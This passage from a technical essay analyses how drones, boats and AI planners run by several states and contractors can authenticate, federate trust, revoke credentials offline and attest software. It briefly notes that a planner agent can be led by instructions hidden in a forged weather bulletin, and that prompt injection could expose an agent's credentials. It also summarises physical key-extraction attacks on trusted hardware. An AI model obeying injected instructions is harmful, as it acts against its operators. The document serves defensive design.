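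A third kind of DID leads to an entry in a ledger, a record of which many parties hold copies. In a consortium ledger, only members may approve entries. A common design works as long as fewer than a third of the members are dishonest, so twelve members can tolerate three. Each new entry then needs eight approvals. Any two groups of eight members out of twelve overlap by at least four:

8 + 8 − 12 = 4

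At most three of the four members who belong to both groups are dishonest, so at least one honest member will refuse to approve two contradictory keys for the same operator. The ledger therefore makes it hard to replace C's key secretly. It does not show that C should have any authority, and the drone needs a recent copy of the ledger to benefit from it.

### Twelve operators compared

If all n operators deal with each other directly, the number of pairwise agreements is

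n(n − 1) / 2 = 12 × 11 / 2 = 66

With a bridge, each operator makes one agreement, so twelve are enough. The table applies when the operators also restrict each root to its owner's names.

| Arrangement | Agreements for 12 operators | Admitting a 13th | What a thief can forge with a stolen key | Who can exclude an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common root | 12 | 1 enrolment | Common root: any operator's agents | The root's holder, for everyone |
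| Pairwise | 66 | Up to 12 agreements | Operator's root: that operator's agents | Each partner, for itself |
| Bridge | 12 | 1 agreement | Operator's root: that operator's agents; bridge's key: almost anyone's | The bridge, for everyone; each operator, for itself |
| Shared list | 12 | 1 entry, which every fleet must download | Operator's root: that operator's agents; keeper's key: anyone's | The keeper, for everyone; each operator, for itself |
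| DIDs without a ledger | Up to 132 one-way decisions about issuers | Up to 24 further decisions | Issuer's key: that issuer's credentials | Each operator, for itself |
| DIDs with a consortium ledger | 12 memberships, plus decisions about issuers | 8 approvals, plus decisions about issuers | Issuer's key: that issuer's credentials | Any 5 members can block a new entry; each operator can reject an issuer for itself |

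Suppose each agreement takes a week and a newcomer negotiates them one at a time. Joining the pairwise patrol fully would take twelve weeks, while joining through a bridge would take one. Either way, the newcomer could start work with its first partner after a week. If only 20 of the 66 pairs ever work together, the patrol needs only 20 pairwise agreements.

A bridge saves this work because B accepts the bridge's judgement of eleven other operators that B may never have examined. B also has to trust the bridge to protect its key. A carelessly run bridge can do more harm than a carelessly run partner, because it can certify a false root for any of the eleven.

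### Keeping each root to its own names

Without naming limits, A's root could sign a certificate for "drone12.b.example", and any machine that accepted A's root would accept the forgery as B's drone. X.509 handles this with name constraints. An issuer's certificate can list the names that the issuer may and may not certify, and these limits also apply to any issuers further down the path.

Suppose the bridge's certificate for A's root permits only names ending in "a.example", and B's certificate for the bridge permits every name except those ending in "b.example". A certificate that A signs for "boat3.a.example" satisfies both rules, but one for "drone12.b.example" violates both. B's exclusion also protects its fleet if someone steals the bridge's key, since the thief could impersonate A or C to B's drones but not another of B's drones.

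If B accepts only names ending in "a.example" from A's root, it will reject a certificate for "planner4.c.example", even though C is A's contractor. B could also accept C's names, but it would then have to examine C. Alternatively, A could issue the planner a certificate for "planner4.c.a.example". B then needs an agreement only with A, and the name shows which state is responsible for the planner.

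Name constraints work only if the receiving software enforces them for the right kind of name. In X.509, a constraint on host names does not apply to a certificate that contains only a URI, the format used for web addresses. An operator whose agents have URI names therefore has to constrain URIs too. Software may also ignore constraints in an operator's own root certificate, so B should put them in the certificate that B signs or in its drones' settings.

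Naming limits do not stop A from lying about its own machines or from choosing a name such as "b-coastguard.a.example" that a tired officer might misread.

### SPIFFE and exchanged key bundles

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, uses pairwise relationships but needs no cross-certificates. Each trust domain has a name and publishes a bundle, a file of its issuers' public keys. C's planner might be called "spiffe://c.example/planner-4", where "c.example" is the trust domain. B's administrators enter the name of C's trust domain, the web address of its bundle and the method for authenticating that address. B's identity server downloads the bundle and passes it to the drones with the name. Drone 7 reads "c.example" in the planner's certificate and verifies the signature using only C's keys.

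The drone therefore enforces the naming limit when it selects a key. Under the standard, B must never merge bundles from different trust domains, because a drone with one merged bundle would accept an identity in A's domain that C had signed. Web browsers, by contrast, check all certificates against one common store. SPIFFE also advises operators not to use the same root key for several trust domains, since every receiving program would then have to check the domain name correctly on its own.

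Each relationship runs in one direction. B can verify C's planner even if C cannot verify B's drone, so mutual authentication takes two relationships. If all twelve operators authenticate one another, they need 132 relationships.

B's administrators must enter C's name themselves because the bundle does not contain it, and guessing it from the web address is dangerous. SPIFFE gives the example of a web-hosting company whose customer publishes a bundle on the company's site. A partner that took the trust domain's name from the address would accept the customer's keys as the hosting company's own. The administrators also need a secure way to receive the three settings, and ordinary email is generally not secure enough. Two coastguards could exchange them in person.

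B's server can authenticate the bundle's address in two ways. One uses ordinary web certificates. C must then own the address's internet domain, according to SPIFFE's *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture*, a guide to the SPIRE identity server. If C later gives up that domain and B keeps downloading from it, the new owner can obtain a valid web certificate and supply its own keys. The other way uses SPIFFE certificates, and B needs a genuine first bundle before it can begin. AGNTCY's *Federation Bundle Profiles* describes a directory service that supports both.

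C can replace its root by publishing the new key before using it, and it can withdraw a stolen key by leaving that key out of the next bundle. If C publishes an empty bundle, it withdraws all its keys, and its partners must then treat every identity from C as invalid. Partners learn of a withdrawal only when they next download the bundle. SPIFFE recommends checking every five minutes if the publisher has set no interval, but the sample bundle in the standard sets an interval of 28 days. A partner that checked every 28 days could accept certificates forged with a stolen key for up to four weeks after C withdrew the key.

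To end the relationship, B stops downloading C's bundle and deletes it from its server and drones. B can do this without anyone's permission and without affecting any other organisation's relationship with C.

The standard also allows one trust domain to serve another's bundle, so B could obtain C's keys from A and authenticate A through a further partner. An attacker who takes over one domain in such a chain can substitute false keys for the next domain's, so SPIFFE discourages long chains. The same problem arises if A publishes its keys on a commercial cloud service, since A must then trust the cloud company to serve the right file.

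SPIFFE's designers classify the standard as stable and designed it for three uses: separate environments inside one company, programs of different companies, and services whose customers use SPIFFE. The key exchange itself would need little change to work between states instead of companies. B would still have to judge whether A protects its root and certifies only the machines it should, because operators in different organisations usually share nothing beyond the data in the exchange.

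### OpenID Federation and trust chains

In OpenID Federation, one or more authorities vouch for members, so each pair of organisations doesn't need a separate agreement. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in its final version in May, adds no functions to version 1.0. It sets out the functions that work with any protocol, so a fleet could use them for something other than human logins.

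Each member publishes a signed statement about itself, containing its public keys and the addresses of the authorities directly above it. Each authority publishes signed statements about the members directly below it. Suppose the patrol has a secretariat as its trust anchor, and A's maritime ministry is an authority below the secretariat. B's software could reach the planner as follows:

1. It downloads the planner's statement about itself, which names the ministry as the authority above it.
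2. It downloads the ministry's statement about the planner, which lists the planner's public keys.
3. It downloads the ministry's statement about itself, which names the secretariat, and the secretariat's statement about the ministry.
4. It verifies the signatures up to the secretariat's key, which B has accepted beforehand, and applies any policies it found on the way.

Hedberg and colleagues call the result a trust chain. An authority can attach policies and constraints that bind the member below it and everyone further down. The secretariat could, for instance, require all of A's agents to use certain kinds of signature. Every statement has an expiry time, so B could collect a chain before launch and let a drone use it until the first statement in it expires.

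The secretariat sits at the top, much like a common root, but a member may belong to several federations. Two members can trust each other if they share at least one trust anchor. If A joined both the patrol's federation and a regional rescue federation, its boats could still prove their identity to rescue partners after the patrol expelled A.

The specification does not use web certificates for its signing keys. Hedberg and colleagues explain that computers differ in which web issuers they trust and that attackers have compromised supposedly trustworthy certificates. They point out that research and academic federations have used self-managed signing keys for over a decade.

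Federations can also issue trust marks, signed statements that a member meets some set of requirements. A mark could certify that an operator stores its drones' keys in tamper-resistant chips. The trust anchor can publish which issuers may award each kind of mark. If the list for a mark is empty, anyone may award that mark, so an administrator who empties the list to block all issuers will instead allow all of them.

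A valid trust chain proves membership and shows that nobody has altered the member's published data. The specification by Hedberg and colleagues largely leaves out broader aspects of trust, such as reliability or good conduct. The patrol's members would have to decide among themselves what an operator must prove to the secretariat before joining.

### What the 2026 internet drafts settle

Several groups have sent the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) proposals for agents, in the form of Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that expire after six months unless their writers renew them, and submitting one does not mean the IETF has approved it.

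*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and several security companies, is the proposal that has advanced furthest. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity, and combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. Each agent receives exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name, and its credentials should be short-lived. The agent's language model must have no access to those credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot make it reveal them.

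To gain access across organisations, C's planner would exchange its current token for a signed grant meant for B's authorisation server. It would present the grant to that server, which would make the final decision and issue the token that B's drones check. This works only if B's server already accepts the signature on the grant, and the draft contains no procedure for establishing that acceptance. B can use the draft's discovery methods to find another server's keys, but still has to decide whether to trust them.

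Kasselman and colleagues also leave out the policy format, the criteria for compliance, and the method for translating a task such as "search the northern area" into permissions. They note that asking a human for confirmation mid-task may need further standards work. The proposal is not yet a standard. The draft reached its third revision in July 2026 and, according to its status page in September, WIMSE, a working group on the identities of programs, has since adopted it and replaced it with its own draft.

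*Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second approach, which uses verifiable credentials to let an agent approach a foreign authorisation server without registering there first. The agent's name is a web address, from which B's server downloads the agent's public keys and credential. The server then verifies the credential's signature. The credential lists the agent's type, the organisation that issued the credential and the scopes the agent may request.

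This would suit C's four-minute helper better than copying agent records between organisations' directories. Diaconu and colleagues note that one service that does this copying, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, updates only every 20 to 40 minutes, so the helper would finish before B's server had a record of it.

Under the proposal, B does not have to register each agent, but it must still decide which operators to accept credentials from. Before B accepts a credential, its server must find the issuing organisation on an explicitly configured list, even if the signature is valid. Each entry should state which credentials B accepts from that organisation, what they may give access to, and when B will review the relationship.

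The web address also becomes a weak point. Diaconu and colleagues describe it as the "sole trust anchor" for an agent's identity across organisations. If the server takes both the keys and the credential from that address, an attacker who controls the address can replace both, and the forged signature will verify. They recommend signing the document separately and watching for unexpected changes. B could also get the issuer's key by another route. If the address is unreachable and B has no stored copy, authorisation fails.

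The draft also covers rogue domains, meaning dishonest or compromised operators with their own consistent set of identity servers. B can use its list to limit which resources such an organisation reaches, and can remove it from the list, but no check in the protocol identifies it as dishonest beforehand. Under the draft, B should map foreign scopes and compliance claims to its own rules, but the organisations have to work out that mapping themselves. The draft expires on 5 February 2027 unless someone renews it, and the IETF has not approved it.

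In a draft that has since expired, King and colleagues proposed letting each trust domain define its own trust anchors and sending requests between domains through gateways. They required some trust relationship between the domains, such as anchors loaded in advance, but did not prescribe a global naming system or registry format. They left for a later version exactly how to represent delegation chains and how to apply OAuth's cross-domain extensions to agents.

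*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) examined how the WIMSE group's work could give agents independent identities. The February draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026. King and colleagues cite it for a model in which a credential names both the agent and its owner or principal, but they left open how software should process the two identities.

### The dispute over a common root

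A common identity system is simpler than eleven separate relationships. Every drone follows the same short path to check a credential, one authority examines all operators by the same rules, and each agent has the same name in every operator's logs. An operator that detects a stolen key reports it only once. These advantages matter for a rescue that starts within the hour.

Whoever holds the common root can also impersonate any member or shut it out, and a state is unlikely to give a rival that power over its boats. The operators could instead split the root's private key into twelve shares, one for each operator, and require eight shares for each signature. No single operator could then forge a certificate, and a thief would have to obtain eight shares. But eight operators, such as four states and their contractors, could still exclude the other four. If the common root served only one operation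 and expired with it, an excluded operator would lose its part in that operation but could keep its own root and its other partnerships.

King and colleagues object to universal identity schemes on practical grounds, because somebody has to govern the names, distribute the trust anchors and make the scheme work in very different settings. They advise operators to keep names within each domain and establish explicit trust between domains. Their objection is strong against one system for all the world's agents, but weaker against one for a patrol of twelve, whose members could each keep their own names beneath a common root and load the root's key in port.

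The second position is to federate the identity systems that operators already have. Kasselman and colleagues argue for reusing established standards because developers working separately often reinvent them, which can lead to incompatible products. States have another reason to federate, since a coastguard that has spent years building an identity system will not want to replace it for one patrol. The usual objection is that federation exposes B to its most careless partner. If someone steals a partner's root signing key, naming limits restrict the thief to that partner's names, and B's own policy limits what those names may do. The thief can still do everything B permits the partner to do, so B should grant less to partners whose methods it cannot inspect.

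Separate agreements are also slow to arrange. Diaconu and colleagues want companies to be able to verify a partner's agents without setting up a bilateral federation each time. Federalists propose a bridge or an OpenID trust anchor, but either one brings back a central body that can exclude members. That body has less power than the holder of a common root as long as operators keep their own roots and can make direct agreements. If the bridge expelled A, for example, B could quickly sign a certificate for A's root.

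People who reject any central issuer would rather let each relying party choose which issuers to trust, and have agents carry credentials from those issuers. No authority could then cut A off from all its partners at once. B could also require two credentials for a risky act, one from A and one from an independent inspector, so that a single dishonest issuer could not authorise it alone.

Anybody can create thousands of identifiers with almost no effort, but a new identifier has no authority until an issuer on B's list vouches for it. This makes B's list as important as any list of roots, and somebody at B has to maintain it. Lost keys are harder to deal with. If C loses the only private key behind its identifier, no central office can restore it. C can register a recovery key in advance, or the members of a consortium ledger can vote to replace the lost key, but a group that can replace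 C's key can also take over C's identity.

Stable identifiers also create a privacy problem, because every organisation that receives one can use it to follow the agent's activities. Diaconu and colleagues note that the agent's home organisation cannot prevent this, and they recommend credentials that reveal only the facts needed for a particular request. Such credentials could hide which firm built the planner, for example, but B will probably insist on an identifier it can trace after a collision.

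For fleets run by several states, federation with separate roots and strict naming limits looks like the best starting point, because a state can leave or be expelled without losing control of its own machines. In the search, A and B need only one agreement, in which each certifies the other's root only for the other's own names. A can certify C's planner as "planner4.c.a.example", and B can cut off both A and C by withdrawing a single certificate.

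## Admitting, checking and expelling machines that may be offline or captured

Suppose drone 7 comes down in the sea at 15:00 and B launches a replacement, drone 20. A and B have certified each other's roots, so A's boats can verify drone 20's certificate. But the boats and drone 20 have never exchanged a message, and both may be too far offshore to reach a server on land. A fishing crew may also pick up drone 7 with its cryptographic keys still stored on it.

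*Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones* (Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes static fleets, whose members stay together for a whole mission, from dynamic fleets, which drones join and leave. The operator of a static fleet can settle every drone's identity before launch. The search uses a dynamic fleet, so its machines must admit and expel one another during the mission.

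### Keys before launch

Drone 20 gets its first identity in the factory. *Onboarding Aircraft*, the drone company DroneUp's account of its own system, describes one way to do this. Each aircraft has a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and computes signatures. When the chip first starts, it generates its own key pair, and the private key never leaves it. The factory then loads a certificate signed by the manufacturer and a root public key that nobody can change later.

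The manufacturer's certificate shows where the chip came from, but not who operates the drone, so B has to add its own certificate at the depot. Because the root key can't be changed, a thief can't make the drone trust a new issuer, but B also can't replace the key if someone steals the matching private key. This is a serious drawback for a state that buys its drones abroad.

Many fleets may have much weaker protection. MAVLink, a message format for small drones, supports signed commands. But according to the abstract of a talk in the Open Source Summit Europe (2026) programme, almost no real fleet using the PX4 autopilot turns signing on, because operators lack ready tools for distributing, replacing and revoking keys in the air. Most swarms therefore obey any correctly formatted command. This is one speaker's claim, not a survey, but it suggests that key management is a bigger obstacle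 than the signatures themselves.

Control of a borrowed drone must also pass securely to the borrower and back. *Civilian-military asset handover* (Ödling, Listou and colleagues, 2026) describes this handover between civilian and military operators as an unsolved challenge. If B borrowed drone 20 from a delivery company, B would want the drone to stop accepting the company's commands during the search. The company would later want assurance that B had left no hidden software on the drone.

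### Identification in the field

*Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms* (Lassfolk and Kari, 2025) describes a scheme for drones from different countries that meet for the first time on a battlefield. It resembles the friend-or-foe identification that military aircraft use, but adds proof of identity to every ordinary message. The scenario is a long defensive war in which a country constantly loses drones and its allies send replacements.

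Before launch, the depot would load drone 20 with:

- its private key, and a certificate that also lists its properties, such as whether it can relay messages;
- the names and public keys of all issuers it should trust, including those of A and C;
- a network address, a random starting number for its messages and an empty list of trusted neighbours.

To send a message, the drone attaches its certificate, the time and the next sequence number. It signs the whole message and transmits everything together. The receiver then makes four checks:

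1. The certificate's issuer must be on the stored list.
2. The sending time must differ from the receiver's clock by no more than a set amount.
3. The certificate must be within its period of validity, and the issuer's signature on it must verify.
4. The sender's signature on the message must verify.

The receiver runs the checks that need the least computation first, so it can discard stale messages and those from unknown issuers before using battery power to verify signatures. It can also store certificates it has already verified, so that it checks one signature per message instead of two.

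None of the four checks requires a reply, and Lassfolk and Kari use that to keep a valuable drone hidden. The drone listens while a cheap relay drone talks to a third machine. It runs the checks on what it overhears and confirms from the relay's certificate that the relay can forward messages. It transmits only after that. An ordinary authentication handshake takes several messages and would reveal the drone before it had identified the relay.

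Drone 20 could join the search in the same way. It would listen for a position report from one of A's boats, check it, and answer with a message containing its own certificate. The boat would run the same four checks on the answer. The two machines would then have identified each other without a server, and the drone would have transmitted only once.

Lassfolk and Kari present the scheme as pseudocode and report no flight tests. They assume that clocks roughly agree, that private keys stay secret, and that the issuers' keys are strong enough to remain safe while equipment is stored for years. They also cite an earlier estimate that the extra fields add 13 to 27 per cent to messages with 500 to 1,000 bytes of data. If those are percentages of the data, the fields take up about 130 bytes, which would more than double the size of a 100-byte position report.

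First contact is also vulnerable to replayed messages. The pseudocode omits the sequence number check because a receiver that has never heard from the sender has no earlier number to compare. An attacker could therefore record a boat's genuine message and immediately retransmit it from somewhere else. The copy would pass all four checks, and a hidden drone might reveal itself to the attacker by answering. If boats also signed their positions, the drone could notice when the position in a message was far beyond radio range.

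Unencrypted certificates also help an enemy track individual drones, and Lassfolk and Kari want more research on how to protect the list of properties.

Passing the checks authenticates drone 20 but does not authorise it to direct one of A's boats. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a companion framework by Lassfolk and Kari as a conceptual one that covers whether a machine may enter a swarm and exchange information. Other mechanisms must control what an admitted machine may physically do.

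A partner that joins after launch is a further problem because its issuer is on nobody's list. Slides from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, compare three ways to organise admission for naval drones. Central authorities give strong top-down control but rule out local decisions. With no central authority, machines can vouch for newcomers on the spot, which suits improvised coalitions. A hybrid keeps the central authorities but also allows local verification. The hybrid seems best for the search. Drone 20 could vouch for a newcomer so that the boats exchange positions with it, but the newcomer could not access imagery until A had approved its issuer.

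### Group authentication

A swarm can also check whether a newcomer belongs to the group without checking an individual certificate. Aydin, Karabulut Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Group Authentication for Drone Swarms*, proposed a method based on a secret polynomial:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

The group's shared encryption key is a₀, the constant term of the polynomial f, and each drone holds the value of f at one point. Any t points determine f, so t − 1 "guard drones" and one genuine newcomer together have exactly enough points to recover the key.

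With t = 2, the polynomial is a straight line, such as f(x) = 5 + 2x. The guard holds the point (1, 7) and the newcomer holds (2, 9), and the line through them meets the vertical axis at 5, the correct key. An impostor who guesses (2, 10) gets a line that meets the axis at 4, so the guard rejects it. The real method uses very large numbers and disguises them so that the drones can test the result without revealing their values. A guard then encrypts the group key for the newcomer. An eavesdropper could replay the newcomer's public data and pass the test, but could not decrypt the key.

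In a simulation, admitting a drone took about 1.2t milliseconds, or about 7 milliseconds for t = 6. The standard 5G procedure, which consults servers in the phone network, took 22 milliseconds. Aydin and colleagues estimate that admitting 100 drones would take about 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the standard procedure. The time saved would hardly matter in a rescue, but being able to admit a drone without contacting land would help.

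Merging two swarms does require contact with the core network. One guard drone requests a valid point on the other swarm's polynomial from the core network and uses it to authenticate itself to that swarm. It then receives the second swarm's group key and distributes it to its own swarm. The core network knows both polynomials, so whoever runs it can create members of either fleet, much as the holder of a common root can. The guard's authentication also admits its whole swarm, including any captured machines.

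A captured drone does more damage under group authentication than under Lassfolk and Kari's scheme. A thief who gets the group key from one drone can read the group's traffic and send messages that could have come from any member, and the others can expel him only by changing the key. If each drone has its own certificate, the thief can impersonate only the captured drone, and the others can refuse it by name. Group authentication is therefore better suited to B's own drones than to a fleet shared with A.

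### Revocation without a connection

Suppose A's boats and drone 20 lose contact with land at 16:00 but can still communicate with each other. At 16:20, boat 3 requests imagery from the drone and presents a certificate that is valid until midnight. Either the boat is still under A's control, or a fishing crew hauled it aboard and A revoked its certificate at 16:05.

The drone has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows will give the same answer. It may share imagery with a thief if it accepts, or turn away a genuine boat if it refuses. No cryptography can solve this, because the drone lacks up-to-date information about the boat.

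*A Blockchain-Based Trust Framework for Resilient Cross-Domain UAV Service Orchestration* (2026) proposes recording credential events on a consortium ledger and using a four-stage protocol to move a drone's credentials between domains. The ledger has the same limit, because drone 20 cannot read entries that operators add after it loses contact.

Expiry limits the harm at a price. Let L be a credential's lifetime and D the length of an outage, and suppose that the boat renewed its credential just before it lost contact or a thief took it:

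time without a valid credential = max(0, D − L)

longest misuse after capture = L

For a 45-minute outage, this gives:

| Lifetime | Time the boat is stranded | Longest misuse after capture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 45 minutes | None | 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | None | 24 hours |

The 10-minute credential cuts off a thief quickly but leaves a genuine boat without a valid credential for most of the outage. With the 24-hour credential, the boat can keep working, but a thief has a full day to act unless the drones he meets receive the revocation sooner. Operators can choose a lifetime in between, but any credential that outlasts the outage also lets a thief act for at least that long. The lifetime must exceed the outage by the interval between renewals. If boats renew every five minutes, a credential may be almost five minutes old when contact fails, so it needs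 a 50-minute lifetime to cover a 45-minute outage.

The calculation also depends on the drone's clock. If the drone takes the time from satellite navigation, an attacker who forges that signal could set the clock back and make an expired certificate look valid.

Switching networks can start an outage, even without jamming or a broken radio. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) points out that a drone crosses a trust boundary whenever it switches from one type of radio network to another. The switch can invalidate its earlier authentication and attestation. When drone 20 leaves phone coverage and changes to a satellite link, it may have to authenticate and attest again while its connection is at its worst.

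Lassfolk and Kari leave revocation to future research. They note that it would be simple to add a list of banned devices and issuers to the receiver's checks, but harder to decide who may add to the list and how to distribute it securely during a mission. Frequent updates drain batteries and break radio silence.

Land stations could broadcast a signed list every few minutes, even when it has not changed. A drone can receive the list without breaking radio silence. If the broadcast stops, the drone can detect that its list is getting old, but not whether new entries have been added.

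Who controls the ban list matters just as much. If any operator could ban any machine, someone who stole one operator's list-signing key could ban the whole fleet. It would be safer to let each operator ban its own machines for everyone, but other operators' machines only for itself. B could then stop its drones from dealing with boat 3 without A's consent, while C's machines would continue to accept the boat until A revoked it. Banning A's issuer would be a much bigger step, because B's drones would no longer recognise any of A's boats.

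### Noticing a captured machine

A short lifetime stops a thief only if the issuer also stops renewing the credential. If the thief keeps boat 3 switched on and connected, it can request a new 10-minute credential every few minutes, and A will issue one each time until someone notices the theft. The thief can then keep using the last credential until it expires. If A takes 30 minutes to notice, the thief has up to 40 minutes in total.

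Ozmen, Farrukh and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Secure Pairing in Drone Swarms*, found that none of the methods they examined for drones to agree on keys fully met a swarm's needs. Stolen keys were the recurring weakness. An attacker who finds a crashed drone can extract its keys, read the swarm's messages and send false ones. Some control chips can block access to their memory, but common open-source flight controllers leave this protection off by default, and a well-equipped attacker can bypass it.

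Ozmen and colleagues suggest using frequent "liveness" checks to find crashed drones and banning any that don't answer. Frequent checks shorten flight times, while infrequent ones give an attacker more time to reach a crashed drone. They also consider deriving keys from shared experience, such as the gusts of wind that all members of a swarm feel. A drone lying on a beach would miss the later gusts and be excluded from the group, but drone 20 would also be excluded because it was still in its depot during the earlier gusts.

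Other designs judge machines by conduct. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) combines signatures with a trust score based on good acts α and bad acts β:

trust = α / (α + β)

A drone with 18 good acts and 2 bad ones scores 0.9. The score is effective against a machine that misbehaves regularly, but a patient attacker can relay 199 messages faithfully, falsify the next and still score 0.995.

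*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) is aimed at attackers who hold valid keys. A swarm manager gives each drone test tasks and updates its estimate that the drone is genuine. Say the estimate starts at 95 per cent, and the drone then flies in a way that 10 per cent of genuine drones and 60 per cent of captured ones would. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.76

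A second such observation lowers it to about 0.35. The manager admits drones with high scores, rejects those with low scores and asks neighbouring drones about the rest.

In a multi-operator fleet, the percentages would be hard to estimate. B's drones may fly differently from A's because they run other software or follow stricter national rules, and a manager trained on A's machines could misclassify this as malicious behaviour. Such scores are more useful for deciding when to withhold risky permissions than for proving capture.

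### Acts that remain permitted

Instead of accepting or refusing everything during an outage, drone 20 could lose its permissions in stages. B might give each machine a 24-hour certificate for identity and tie the riskier acts to the age of the last signed revocation list:

| Age of the last list | What drone 20 may do |
|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | Everything in its current scope |
| 10 to 60 minutes | Finish its search pattern, exchange positions, drop a marker |
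| Over 60 minutes | Avoid collisions, transmit its position, return to base |

In a 45-minute outage, the drone would stop sending imagery to partners after 10 minutes but keep searching. A thief with boat 3 could get imagery from the drone for at most 10 minutes after the drone received its last list, but could keep exchanging positions for up to an hour. An act is low-risk if it does little damage in the wrong hands or if B can reverse it. Sending imagery is not low-risk because B can't get the imagery back.

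An attacker can trigger the restricted state by jamming the link to land, so the operators should also consider what an attacker would gain from it. If the drone went home after ten minutes, anyone with a jammer could end the search. For acts that may save a life, such as dropping a raft beside a swimmer, B could give permission before launch and not make it depend on the list.

In *Computing on the Fly*, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 47 experts on civilian drones. They list authentication and attestation over poor or broken links among the unsolved problems. They recommend adapting the checks to the type of airspace and to whether the link is full, degraded or lost, and expect the research to take five to seven years.

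The fallback rules must also withstand attack. In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose moving expiry times and human approvals from software into a programmable chip. A separate layer near the motors would limit thrust and trigger an emergency override. If an attacker deceived the planner into requesting a forbidden manoeuvre, the hardware would block it. The proposal is a concept without a prototype, and they have not yet worked out how to change the rules when machines join or leave.

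### Attestation of B's drone

A's boats use certificates to check whose key drone 20 holds, and they can use attestation to check which software the drone started. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the roles involved. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make its own decision. The RFC represents IETF consensus but is informational, not a standard.

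If drone 20 asks to receive the positions of A's boats, the process could run as follows:

1. When the drone starts, code in its read-only memory computes a hash of the program that loads the operating system. That program hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the flight software.
2. The drone, as the attester, signs these hashes together with a fresh random number from the verifier.
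3. The verifier uses the chipmaker's endorsement to check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software, and signs a result.
4. A's boat, as the relying party, reads the result and grants full access, limited access or none.

When C's planner sends the drone a command, the planner becomes the attester and the drone becomes the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use for dangerous equipment such as power grids, where a controller accepts commands only from machines whose software meets its policy. They also allow for reduced access when a machine cannot be attested, which fits the staged permissions above.

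Someone has to run the verifier. According to a summary among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to judge evidence itself, and the verifier needs endorsements and reference values from others. Here, the reference values for drone 20 would come from B. If A runs the verifier, A can confirm that the drone started the software B listed, but not that the software is trustworthy. B could show A the source code, but that might reveal military secrets. The two states could instead pay a neutral laboratory to inspect the software and publish only its hash.

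The drone can also obtain a result before launch and carry it like a passport, so the boat needs no link to the verifier. But the result only describes the drone as it was at the depot. If a thief changes the drone's software an hour later, the old result still verifies until it expires, so the earlier trade-off between short and long lifetimes applies here too. The boat can instead forward fresh evidence to the verifier, but that requires a connection.

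Checking every drone separately also takes time. *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation* presents what it calls the first attestation scheme for whole swarms and demonstrates it with two proof-of-concept implementations. RFC 9334 describes a related arrangement in which a lead device collects evidence from others and passes it on. One of B's drones with a satellite link could do this for five drones that lack one.

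If all the keys and endorsements are sound, a good result shows that a genuine chip reported particular hashes at a particular time. Approved software can still contain a fault, and an attacker may exploit it after start-up to change the program in memory. The hashes from start-up would not show that change.

The gap is wider for learned models. Suppose drone 20 uses a neural network to recognise people in the water. A hash can confirm that B has not altered any of the network's millions of numbers since a test. But the unchanged network may still overlook a swimmer in unfamiliar light, and two networks with different hashes may behave alike. Butler and colleagues warn that neural networks can respect a constraint in training and violate it in a new situation. The hash lets A connect the drone to earlier test results, which are the only evidence of how the model behaves.

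A planner that follows an attacker's instructions in a forged weather bulletin also passes attestation, because its program and model are still the approved versions.

### Keys extracted from trusted hardware

Attestation fails completely if someone can copy the key that signs the evidence. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail on trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors. These are protected areas meant to keep a program secret even from the computer's owner. The researchers placed a home-made device between the processor and its memory and studied the encrypted traffic.

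Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, say that a hobbyist can build the device for under $1,000, while earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and had trusted status, which let them sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also passed off an attestation from a different computer's Nvidia processor as their own. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected program.

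TEE.fail was one of several such attacks. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes three that all work because the processors always encrypt the same data under the same key to the same ciphertext. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk lists earlier breaches of these protections, including one in 2023 that needed only software.

A quick fix is unlikely. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in its existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures, because its product is not designed to resist physical attacks.

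That position makes sense when a bank rents servers from a cloud company and trusts it to guard the building. It is of little use to A when the suspect is B or C. Unlike a thief, who has to find a machine and work on it before its owner notices the loss, an operator already has its machines, can buy spares for practice, and can take as long as it likes. The operator may then need only one extracted key to vouch for many altered machines.

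Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in commercial systems whose designers had used this hardware to avoid trusting operators. They showed that a dishonest operator of one such system, which assembles transactions for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, could extract secrets and profit from other users' trades without detection.

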